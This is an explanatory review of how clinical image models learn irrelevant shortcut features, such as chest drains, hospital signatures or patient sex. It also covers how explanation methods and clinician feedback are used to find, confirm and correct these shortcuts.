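# Using explanations and clinicians' feedback to find and correct irrelevant features in clinical AI models

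## Irrelevant features in clinical models, and the feedback loop meant to correct them

Clinical AI models estimate a diagnosis or a risk from a patient's data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a hospital record. Most are trained on labelled past cases by adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can learn to use anything in the data that tends to accompany a label, even if it isn't medically valid evidence. One line of research tries to find and remove this reliance on irrelevant features by showing clinicians explanations of a model's predictions and retraining the model with their corrections.

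Chest drains are a standard example. Doctors insert these tubes to let out trapped air after diagnosing a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that drains are common among the pneumothorax cases in a large public X-ray collection, and that a model may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the subtler collapse. In an emergency department, such a model could miss the patients who need it most, because someone who has just arrived with a collapsed lung has no drain yet.

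Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Developers usually split one pool of cases in two, train the model on one part and test it on the other. This guards against memorised answers but not against reliance on the drain, because the test X-rays come from the same hospitals, where doctors treated the same disease in the same way. A model that detects drains will therefore score well on them. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes the same problem with text labels on images. Test results look excellent while the labels are present, but the model fails badly elsewhere.

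### Terms

An irrelevant feature is something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the clinical question. A shortcut is a model's reliance on such a feature. An irrelevant feature that is a visible or measurable mark in the data, such as a ruler beside a mole or the noise of a particular scanner, is usually called an artifact. Terms vary considerably between papers. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" (after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic) as names for the same phenomenon.

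The most common measure of accuracy in this literature is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

An explanation is any output meant to show why a model gave a prediction. Clinical work uses several kinds:

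- A heatmap gives each part of an image a score for its contribution to the prediction. *RoentMod*, a paper on altering chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, describes the typical computation: the score is the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if the value of that pixel changed slightly.
- A concept score measures how far the prediction depends on a nameable thing, for instance a band-aid. Researchers represent the thing as a direction in the model's internal activations, a concept vector.
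- A counterfactual image is a version of the original altered just enough to change the prediction. The difference between the two images points to what the model used.
- A readable model term is a piece of a simple model that a person can inspect directly, such as a curve of predicted risk against age.
- A written reason is text that a language model produces along with its answer.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what determined the prediction, regardless of whether the explanation seems sensible to a doctor. For example, a heatmap concentrated on the lung will falsely reassure a radiologist if the model based its prediction on a chest drain.

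### Where irrelevant features come from

Some irrelevant features come from how an image is taken, stored or processed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods on recent models and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had obtained the training data, which they called a nearly ideal setting for shortcuts, and noted that developers had gathered CT scans for COVID-19 in the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast, which differed between the positive and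 negative cases in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays that computer scientists had assembled. The same tests found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Treatment also leaves traces, and the drain is the clearest example. The equipment used can also indicate how ill a patient is. Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, so a model may learn to associate portable images with pneumonia.

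The hospital where an X-ray was taken can act as an irrelevant feature. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

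The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUROC compares each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, and the pooled score was higher than both because it included pairs from different hospitals. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other cases from NIH, so nearly three quarters of all pairs matched a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate and ignored the X-ray, which had an AUROC of 0.861.

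They then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Each of five sets held 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall, and only the division of cases between the two hospitals changed. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two and 0.641 on images from Indiana. Internal scores rose as the difference between the hospitals grew, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap and the size of the fall there is uncertain. However, the gap between internal and external scores in the unequal sets is well beyond chance.

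The networks could recognise the hospital from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, which differ by site, but they did not need them. A separate network built to name the source hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would have achieved little. Even within Mount Sinai, a network told portable images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia rates in the two groups differed (41.1% and 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted, which the team noticed only when they went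 through images by hand.

Another group of irrelevant features is patient attributes such as sex, age or race, which models can detect in images where a doctor would see very little sign of them. In a study of more than 25,000 knee X-rays, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, neither of which can be seen in a knee. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, and for the same images 98.7% for sex, 92.1% for race and 98.2% for the clinic that took the X-ray. The diet figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients abstained, since a model that always gives the more common answer can also score above 50%. The networks probably predicted diet indirectly, because it varies with who the patients are and where they live, and the images contain traces of both. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show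 if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, adds that attempts to remove these influences had only marginal success. When the researchers blocked one pattern, the networks learned another they had not used before.

Patient sex can distort a real diagnosis in the same way. Müller and Berens treat it as a confounder for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in a public chest X-ray collection. If most training patients with effusion are the same sex, the network can use signs of sex as a stand-in for fluid, and its accuracy drops when the association weakens or reverses in new patients. Across their datasets, the models' reliance on such a stand-in depended on the strength of the association during training.

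The last source of irrelevant features is biology. Pathologists have hoped that models could infer gene mutations from ordinary stained tissue slides and so spare patients a molecular test. A study led from the University of Warwick examined such models in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. According to the university's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026), a model meant to detect mutations in BRAF, a cancer-associated gene, may depend on microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. The BRAF prediction is right when the mutation and the instability occur together, as they often do, but becomes unreliable when one occurs without the other.

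The Warwick researchers exposed this by testing the models inside subgroups, for example only in tumours with microsatellite instability or only in high-grade breast cancers. The correlated feature hardly varies within a subgroup, so the models could no longer rely on it, and their accuracy fell substantially. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports similar declines when the researchers grouped patients by the total number of mutations in the tumour. The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess by eye. For some predictions, grade alone was around 75% accurate and the AI systems were just over 80% accurate.

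### Features with medical meaning

Unlike a scanner's contrast setting, microsatellite instability is a biological property of the tumour, and a chest drain is evidence that a patient had a collapsed lung. Whether either counts as irrelevant depends on the question the model has to answer. A drain is a good clue for a researcher sorting old X-rays by diagnosis, but it is useless or misleading to an emergency doctor who wants to know whether the lung is collapsed now. A slide model that relies on microsatellite instability might help decide which tumours to sequence first, but it cannot replace sequencing, because treatment depends on the BRAF mutation itself.

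The usual safeguard, testing the model at another hospital, also fails to catch these cases, because doctors everywhere put drains into collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues observe that a model which exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still have limited clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues likewise conclude that good results on external data are insufficient to show that a model relies on medically relevant signs. Accuracy figures from any hospital cannot show which evidence is valid, so someone with clinical knowledge has to decide.

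### The feedback loop

Explanatory interactive learning is a way to put that judgment into training. A person sees the model's prediction and its explanation and corrects either, and the model learns from the correction. For the collapsed lung the loop runs as follows:

1. The model predicts. It gives an X-ray a high probability of pneumothorax.
2. Software computes an explanation, say a heatmap, and most of the score falls on the drain.
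3. A radiologist judges the two separately. The lung has indeed collapsed, and the drain is not a valid reason to think so.
4. The radiologist corrects the explanation by marking the drain as irrelevant.
5. Developers retrain the model with the correction, for example by adding copies of the image in which they have altered the drain and kept the label.
6. Developers retest the model on cases where drain and disease come apart, such as a fresh collapse without a drain, or a drain in a lung that has re-expanded.

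The judgment in step 3 has four possible outcomes, each of which calls for different feedback.

| Prediction | Reason | Example | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model detects the collapse from the edge of the lung | None |
| Right | Wrong | The model detects the collapse from the drain | Keep the label and mark the drain as irrelevant |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misses a collapse because there is no drain | Correct the label, and the explanation too if the fault is visible |
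| Wrong | Right | The model uses the edge of the lung and still misses a small collapse | Correct the label, leave the explanation alone, add similar cases |

Correcting explanations is most useful when the model makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason. In ordinary training the clinician supplies only labels, and confirming a correct label does not teach the model to stop relying on the drain. It also adds one more example in which drain and disease coincide. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore ask for a correction of the explanation in this case. When the prediction is wrong, they ask only for the right label because they assume the explanation must also be wrong. Their scheme therefore excludes wrong predictions made for the right reason. That seems too strict for medical images. A heatmap shows where the evidence lay but not how the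 model interpreted it, and a model can use the correct part of the lung and misjudge what is there. If the clinician marked that area as irrelevant, retraining would push the model away from the evidence it needs. The original label is also worth checking in these cases, since it may be wrong.

Developers can also correct shortcuts by rebalancing the training data so that, for instance, men and women have effusions equally often, or by forcing the network to keep information about sex separate from information about effusions. The best models in Müller and Berens' comparison combined both approaches. But their methods require a label for the confounder in the training data, so someone has to suspect it beforehand. Nobody at Mount Sinai had recorded "inverted colours" as a variable. A clinician who looks at explanations might notice such a feature without being told what to look for, which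 is the main argument for the feedback loop.

The main argument against relying on this feedback loop is that people can only correct what an explanation displays and what they are able to recognise. A radiologist can draw around a drain, but could not have circled the hospital signature that Zech and colleagues found, because it was spread over most of the image. A further problem is that a heatmap will always highlight something, even when the task is impossible. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the knee study's predictions of diet also came with heatmaps, which the article calls spurious.

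### Origins of the approach

The idea predates its medical use, and Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, trace it to "explanatory debugging", which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2010. Their later prototype, EluciDebug, sorted emails and showed users which words counted towards each category and by how much. Users could raise or lower a word's weight directly. This helped them understand the system and adapt it faster, but it suited a very simple type of model in which every word has its own weight. A neural network for X-rays has no separate weight for each feature that a user could adjust.

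In 2017 Ross and colleagues corrected models by constraining the gradients of the prediction with respect to the input, so that training discouraged a network from using the parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant. In 2019 Teso and Kersting made correction a repeated exchange, which they named explanatory interactive learning. The program selects an unlabelled case from which it is likely to learn a lot, then shows the user its prediction and an explanation. The user's corrections become extra training examples in which the irrelevant part is changed but the label stays the same. The cycle ends when the program reaches its limit on questions or the model is good enough.

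In their tests on small pictures of clothing, a network trained without corrections classified 97.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding five extra examples for each corrected component raised the test figure to 85.8%, and the gradient constraint of Ross and colleagues raised it to 85.3%. The evidence on human users was much more limited. Seventeen undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about a machine that classified black-and-white images of nine pixels, a task very different from a radiologist's work.

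Schramowski and colleagues applied the approach to scientific research in 2020. Teso and colleagues cite that work, along with COVID-19 diagnosis, as an example of models relying on confounds that standard evaluation does not easily reveal. They also restate eight principles from Kulesza's group for this kind of exchange, including that explanations should be faithful and not overwhelm the user, that changes should be easy to reverse, and that the system should always act on feedback. No general method yet satisfies all eight, and some conflict. A complete explanation of a large network would overwhelm anyone, and always acting on feedback means applying mistaken corrections too.

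## Using explanations to find a suspected irrelevant feature

To find an irrelevant feature, developers start with the training data and list the features that a model could exploit. They then compute explanations to see which of these the model seems to use, and whether it seems to use any that they didn't list. A clinician judges the findings. The team must still confirm any resulting suspicion by experiment.

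### Listing suspects from the data

Listing suspected features before looking at explanations helps because explanations are better at revealing features with a visible shape and a definite location. Someone who starts with a list knows to test whether the model relies on the hospital, for example, even if no heatmap highlights it.

Much of the list comes from details recorded with the images, such as the hospital, department, scanner, date, and the patient's age and sex. The rest comes from comparing images of each class side by side. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses public collections that contain several such features. In the skin images, band-aids tend to appear beside benign lesions, and rulers and ink marks beside malignant ones. In the endoscopy images, an insertion tube appears mostly when the bowel is normal. Pacemakers appear more often in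 chest X-rays of enlarged hearts than in those of healthy patients.

Inspecting images by hand also exposes errors that would mislead every later step. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a skull X-ray with lung-disease labels in one public chest X-ray collection and a plain grey image in another. Software produced some of their drain labels, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain the labels had missed.

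G-AUDIT, a method that Drenkow and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, can rank a long list of recorded attributes by how well each one predicts the label and how easily a model can detect it in the input. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it is both predictive and detectable. A patient's postcode may predict disease, but an image model cannot exploit it unless the image contains some trace of it. Recognising the scanner does not help a model predict disease if disease is equally common on every scanner.

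In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, for example, the hospital would rank near the top, since pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH and a network could easily tell the two hospitals' images apart. The department within Mount Sinai would rank lower. It was just as easy to detect, but the two departments had much closer pneumonia rates, so the department is a weaker clue to the label.

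Developers can run G-AUDIT before training a diagnostic model because it examines only the dataset. It can only rank recorded attributes, so it would have missed the inverted colours at Mount Sinai.

A high rank also does not show that a particular model uses the attribute. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained one network to detect pleural effusion on data in which the patient's sex almost determined the label, and another on balanced data. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of both networks, with AUROCs of 0.924 for the first and 0.909 for the second. But the balanced network performed far better than the first when each was judged on the patient group where it did worst, so only the first seems to have relied heavily on sex for the diagnosis.

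### Heatmaps of single cases

The simplest explanation to produce is a heatmap for one case. Three methods are common in medical imaging:

- Input gradients score each pixel by its gradient, as described earlier. The reader sees a detailed but speckled map, because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients.
- Grad-CAM works at a late layer of the network. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by how strongly the prediction depends on it, adds the grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The reader sees a smooth blob, often too coarse to separate a thin tube from the lung behind it.
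- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the score reaches the pixels. The reader sees a fairly fine map. The computation also leaves a score on every neuron along the way, and several of the methods below use those internal scores.

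All three can reveal an artifact in a specific place, such as a band-aid or a pacemaker. They are much less useful for a change in brightness or colour, because it affects the whole image and there is no specific area for the map to highlight. An artifact that overlaps the lesion is also hard to identify, because the highlighted area looks medically relevant.

A heatmap also cannot highlight a feature whose absence caused the model's error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) demonstrated this by adding a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. It could not highlight the square, because the test photograph did not contain one. The same problem arises when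 a model misses a fresh lung collapse because there is no drain, and the heatmap could look reasonable.

Bacha and George found the cause by going back to the training images. For each one, they compared how training on it would change the network's parameters with how training on the misclassified photograph would change them. The closest matches were sheep with red squares. They then computed a heatmap of the pixels in the training image that were responsible for the match, and it fell mostly on the square. The test used a single artificial mark in a two-class problem, so it is uncertain how clearly the technique would pick out a drain among thousands of X-rays.

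Reviewing cases one at a time is also slow. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) give this in *Reveal to Revise* as a reason to analyse explanations in bulk. The same group has compared several ways of doing so.

### Sorting many heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, sorts a large set of heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it exposed a model that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The procedure is as follows:

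1. Take images from one class, for instance all the melanomas. If the set mixes classes, the groups may simply reproduce the diagnoses.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image.
3. Measure how much each pair of heatmaps differs.
4. Group similar heatmaps and plot the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
5. Open the images in any group that lies apart from the rest and look for what they share.

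The assumption is that a model handles images with an artifact differently from other images, so the heatmaps for images with the artifact should resemble one another. Whether they do depends on where the artifact appears. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to a network that classified skin lesions. Images with the black circle that some microscopes leave around a lesion formed a clear group, since the circle is in the same place in each of them, but images with rulers were scattered across the whole map.

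This is because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. A ruler may lie along any edge and at any angle, so two heatmaps that both highlight a ruler can have almost no highlighted pixels in common. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the scores that relevance propagation assigns to an internal layer. They kept only the highest score for each learned pattern anywhere in the image, so each image became a list of how much each pattern contributed, regardless of position. The ruler images formed a separate group when the researchers analyzed these lists.

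Internal scores can also reveal features that have no specific position in the image. In another test, Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart. A network trained on these images used the brightness as a shortcut, and SpRAy on an internal layer clearly separated the brightened X-rays from the others. A person still has to notice the difference in brightness, which is easier with the two groups side by side.

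SpRAy has more trouble finding an artifact that affects a large part of the class. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of static to half of the heart tracings that showed a thickened left ventricle. The affected tracings formed a coherent group, but the group was not an outlier because the network routinely used the static to make this diagnosis.

The same may well be true of chest drains. In the test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 X-rays with a collapsed lung contained a drain and 973 did not. A search for unusual reasoning could miss a shortcut that applies to most of the class, and such a shortcut is likely to do more damage than a rare one.

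For these cases, Pahde and colleagues used prototypical concept-based explanations. This method, developed by Dreyer and colleagues, describes the typical strategies within a class instead of looking for exceptions. It fits a small number of clusters to the internal scores and treats the centre of each as a prototype. For each prototype, it shows representative images and the learned patterns that contributed most. For the heart tracings, one prototype clearly relied on the static and covered half of the test cases, the same share that the researchers had altered. The method also identified the insertion tube as one strategy for predicting a normal bowel.

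The prototype-based method was less successful with pacemakers. No single prototype stood out, because a neuron that seemed to respond to such devices scored highly in all of them. SpRAy had separated the pacemaker images easily, so neither method is better in every case, even on the same X-ray collection.

### Looking at the concepts a network has learned

While SpRAy sorts cases, another approach is to check whether any of the patterns the network has learned should have no role in the diagnosis. Concept relevance propagation does this with a restricted version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the score back only through one chosen neuron, or one group of neurons that detects the same pattern across the image. The heatmap then shows only the part of the image that affected the prediction through that pattern.

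For each pattern, the software collects the images in which the pattern mattered most and darkens everything except the relevant area. The reader sees a small gallery, such as a dozen crops that all show band-aids. The number of galleries depends on the size of the network, so the workload does not grow with the number of patients.

In the galleries, Pahde and colleagues saw that networks that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand were using a shortcut. The shortcut was the lead "L" that radiologists place beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The images in the collection are scaled so that all the hands are about the same size, which enlarges a small child's hand more than a teenager's and enlarges the "L" with it. A large "L" therefore means a young child. The researchers found no SpRAy group that matched this shortcut.

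They do not explain why no group formed. The marker may appear in so many of the images that using it was ordinary behaviour for the network, as with the static in the heart tracings. The galleries show that the network responds to the letter, but a person has to work out that the letter's size reveals the age. A radiologist who knew how the images had been prepared would have a good chance of making that connection.

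Since a network can have hundreds or thousands of patterns, it helps to sort them too. In 2025 Pahde and colleagues compared patterns by how their contributions rose and fell across a set of images, and plotted those with similar uses close together. The outliers for melanoma included one group that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint. A related method that compares patterns by what activates them picked out rulers and white hair. The network used exactly the same neurons for rulers to predict both melanoma and benign keratosis, a harmless growth, so a pattern found in one class is worth checking in the others.

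The brightened X-rays gave the opposite result to the "L" marker. SpRAy had separated them easily, but the map of patterns contained no outlier for brightness. The researchers also looked up the patterns that mattered most for these images, but the galleries did not make the brightness apparent. A gallery works best for something that a person can recognise in a crop, such as a ruler, rather than a slightly lighter patch of lung.

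### Fitting a concept vector to find the rest

SpRAy and the galleries usually supply a few dozen examples of a suspected artifact. A concept vector computed from these examples can be used to search the whole dataset for more. The vector can combine many neurons, which helps because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, or encode a feature that other neurons also encode.

To fit the vector, developers choose a layer and record its activations for images with the artifact and images without it. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and the list of weights is the concept vector, written *h*. If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for a new image *x*, the image's score is

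*s*(*x*) = *h* · *a*(*x*),

meaning that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. A high score suggests that the image contains the artifact.

The classifier is trained to separate the two sets as well as possible, so it may give weight to neurons that only help cancel out unrelated variation. The resulting direction is good at detecting the artifact but may not match the change that the artifact causes in the network. An alternative, the pattern-based vector, is the covariance between activations and artifact labels divided by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it. Pahde and colleagues prefer the classifier's vector for finding images with the artifact and the pattern-based vector for correcting the model.

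Software then ranks the images that nobody has marked as containing the artifact, a person checks those with the highest scores, and developers refit the vector with the corrected labels. These steps are repeated until the labels stop changing. For rulers and pacemakers, the highest-scoring unmarked images contained artifacts that the original annotators had missed.

The choice of layer can decide whether the search works. For pacemakers, a vector from an early layer of one network (VGG16) ranked the images with an AUROC of 0.70 and an average precision of 0.16, while a vector from a later layer reached 0.98 and 0.87. Average precision summarises how many of the images near the top of the list are correct, so a reviewer using the early layer would have seen mostly false alarms. Band-aids and the brightness change were easy to find at almost any layer. AUROC alone can make a search for a rare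 artifact look better than it is. In a vision transformer, another type of network, the AUROC for pacemakers was 0.86, but the average precision was only 0.47.

The same vector can locate the artifact within an image. Developers multiply each activation by its weight and pass the products back to the pixels by relevance propagation. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the image's high artifact score, rather than to its diagnosis. Developers can then apply a threshold to the heatmap to outline the artifact, so nobody has to draw around every ruler by hand.

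The outline follows what the network detects, which may differ from what a person would draw. For the microscope artifact, the networks responded only to the edge of the black circle, so the outline missed most of the black area. The best layer for locating an artifact can also differ from the best layer for finding the affected images. Developers therefore need to check a sample of the outlines before using them for retraining.

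Someone must already have noticed the artifact to build a concept vector for it. Some methods extract directions from the activations without labels, but a person must still inspect these directions, and the artifact may not correspond to any of them.

### Counterfactual images read by physicians

Heatmaps and galleries both direct attention to part of the image, whereas a counterfactual image can show a change across the whole image. A generative model produces the counterfactual, keeping it realistic and otherwise similar to the original.

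In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues used this technique to audit five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers had to distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them. Dermatologists compared the altered images and identified the medically meaningful features that differed. Dermatologists use some of these features themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

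This method can reveal features such as colour balance. A heatmap cannot mark colour balance because it has no outline, and few people would think to list it in advance, but a dermatologist can see at once when two versions of the same lesion differ in it. Physicians can also describe a difference in their own terms, so the method needs no prepared list of concepts.

However, the generative model may change several features together, for instance by darkening a lesion and warming the colours, so the pair of images does not show which change affected the classifier. The generative model may also make changes that have no effect on the classifier, or fail to make one that would. Physicians can only report differences large enough to see. Finding out which change was responsible requires a targeted edit of one feature, which is the next stage of the work.

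### Diffuse and hidden signals

Some irrelevant features, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, are spread across the image and hard for a person to recognise. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to find such features by comparing three networks: the model under audit, a model trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and a model that predicts sex from the same type of image.

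For each network, software computes heatmaps on a common set of test images and divides every heatmap into regions, such as the squares of a grid. It ranks the regions in each image by their average score and takes the median rank of each region across all images. This gives each network a single ranking that shows which parts of the image the network generally relies on.

If the audited model uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's. But the rankings may be similar even if it doesn't, since any network for chest X-rays is likely to rank the chest above the corners. OSCAR corrects for this with a partial correlation. It uses linear regression to predict the audited model's ranking from the balanced model's and keeps the errors, then does the same for the sex model. The correlation between the two sets of errors measures the similarity that the balanced model's ranking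 doesn't explain. Multiplying the two errors for each region gives a map of where that similarity comes from.

Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with a training set of 10,000 images, in which 4,975 women had a pleural effusion and 4,975 men did not. Only the other 50 images broke this pattern. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and just under 0.8 for another. As the researchers added more such images, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should if it tracks the shortcut. The first network's map was spread over much of the image, while the second's suggested a more local cue near one corner. Breast tissue could explain part of the spread, though the researchers caution that this human explanation may not match what the network does.

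The method requires a suspected attribute that has been recorded, enough data to train a balanced model, and images aligned so that a region covers the same anatomy in each patient. The balanced model may retain some of the shortcut, which would hide part of the problem. The training set in this test was also far more skewed than most clinical data, so the high correlations are weak evidence of how well OSCAR would detect a mild shortcut.

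Another approach is to track how a prediction develops inside the network. In earlier work with artificial artifacts, Boland and colleagues found that noise spread over the image affected confidence in early layers, while a small coloured square affected it in later ones. Using real artifacts, Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same difference in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Without changing MedCLIP itself, they attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, to successive points in its image-processing network and trained each one to make the diagnosis from the information available at that point.

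For collapsed lungs, the probes' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 blocks and then rose. This late rise would be expected if the network were detecting a localised feature such as a drain, but also if it were detecting the disease itself. Confidence also rose for collapsed lungs without a drain, and the final probe's AUROC was only slightly higher for X-rays with a drain (0.840) than for those without (0.812).

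In a Spanish collection, the probes for the same disease became more confident by the third block, which fits a diffuse feature such as the noise of a particular scanner. The researchers regard this evidence as inconclusive. One of the two scanner groups had only four positive cases in the test set, and its images also had an "R" marker in the corner, which is a localised feature. Since the probes were newly trained, the results show what a classifier can learn from MedCLIP's features, not how MedCLIP itself makes predictions. For now, the depth at which confidence rises is a weak hint about the type of feature to look for.

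The most fine-grained search examines individual attention heads. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, and each attention head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from each patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of one vision transformer for any that concentrated on a single spot. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, the head that stood out gave 34.6% of its weight to one patch in that corner, about 68 times the share that an even spread would give.

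The head focused on that corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays (62%). When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic surrounding texture, the weight on the lungs rose by half in the affected images and stayed the same in the others. This is good evidence that the text, or the contrast it creates, causes the head to focus there.

The head's focus on the corner text does not show that any diagnosis depended on that text. The researchers had found the head in a network that was trained on everyday photographs and had never learned to diagnose X-rays. When they switched off the same head in a chest X-ray classifier, 4.9% of predictions changed for images in which the head concentrated on the corner, and 5.2% changed for the rest. When they also switched off two more heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%.

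Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing a few heads makes no difference because the network stores the information about the text in many places. That is possible, but the figures would be the same if the classifier ignored the text, so their claim that ordinary testing misses a dangerous mechanism goes beyond the evidence. The study is useful for its list of heads and image regions that someone could test.

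### Judging an unusual finding

Every method here shows that a model treats some images unusually or responds to an unexpected pattern, but neither observation proves that the feature is irrelevant. Pahde and colleagues point out that an outlier can reflect clinically valid reasoning that the model rarely uses. For instance, a rare subtype of melanoma might well form its own small group, and training the model to ignore it would be a serious mistake.

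This can be hard for a developer to judge. For example, Pahde and colleagues list a bluish tint as an artifact in their skin-lesion network, and a camera or lamp could produce one. But dermatologists also count a blue-white veil over part of a lesion among the signs of melanoma. Someone who can read such images has to look through the gallery and decide whether the colour comes from the lesion or from how the photograph was taken. It may be both, if the network uses the same neurons for each.

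Ink marks on the skin, like chest drains, have a medical meaning. A dermatologist who draws around a mole has usually found it suspicious, so a model that relies on the mark would only repeat a judgment a doctor had already made. Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and clinicians judge such findings together. Developers are more likely than clinicians to know how the software cropped, scaled or brightened the data.

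A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model uses no irrelevant features. Used alone, SpRAy would have missed the "L" marker, and the map of learned patterns would have missed the brightness change. Teams should combine methods according to the features on their list. The following table shows which methods suit which features.

| Type of feature | Methods to try first | What can go wrong |
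|---|---|---|
| Recorded attribute, such as hospital or scanner | G-AUDIT | It ranks risks in the data and does not show that a model uses them |
| Mark in a fixed place, such as a microscope's black circle | Single heatmaps; SpRAy on heatmaps | The mark may overlap the lesion and look like valid evidence |
| Object that moves around, such as a ruler | SpRAy on an internal layer; concept galleries | SpRAy on ordinary heatmaps scatters the cases |
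| Mark whose size matters, such as the "L" on hand X-rays | Concept galleries | The reader has to work out which property of the mark is the clue |
| Artifact in a large share of a class, such as a chest drain | Prototypes; concept galleries | It may not appear as an outlier |
| Change in brightness | SpRAy on an internal layer; prototypes | Concept galleries may not make it visible |
| Colour balance or skin texture | Counterfactual images read by physicians | Several features may change at once |
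| Diffuse signs of a known attribute, such as sex | OSCAR | It needs aligned images and a balanced comparison model |
| Feature missing from the misclassified image | Tracing the error back to training images | The evidence so far comes from an artificial example |
| Further examples of an artifact already found | Concept vector | The wrong layer produces many false alarms |

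## Confirming that the model relies on a suspected feature

A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant feature is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on that feature. For example, *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a system that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of the system's heatmaps and found that 31 (26.7%) missed the disease, mostly because they highlighted hardware such as pacemaker leads. The system may have learned that patients with such hardware tend to be sicker. But some heatmap methods highlight thin, bright lines with sharp edges, such as leads, whether or not the network uses them.

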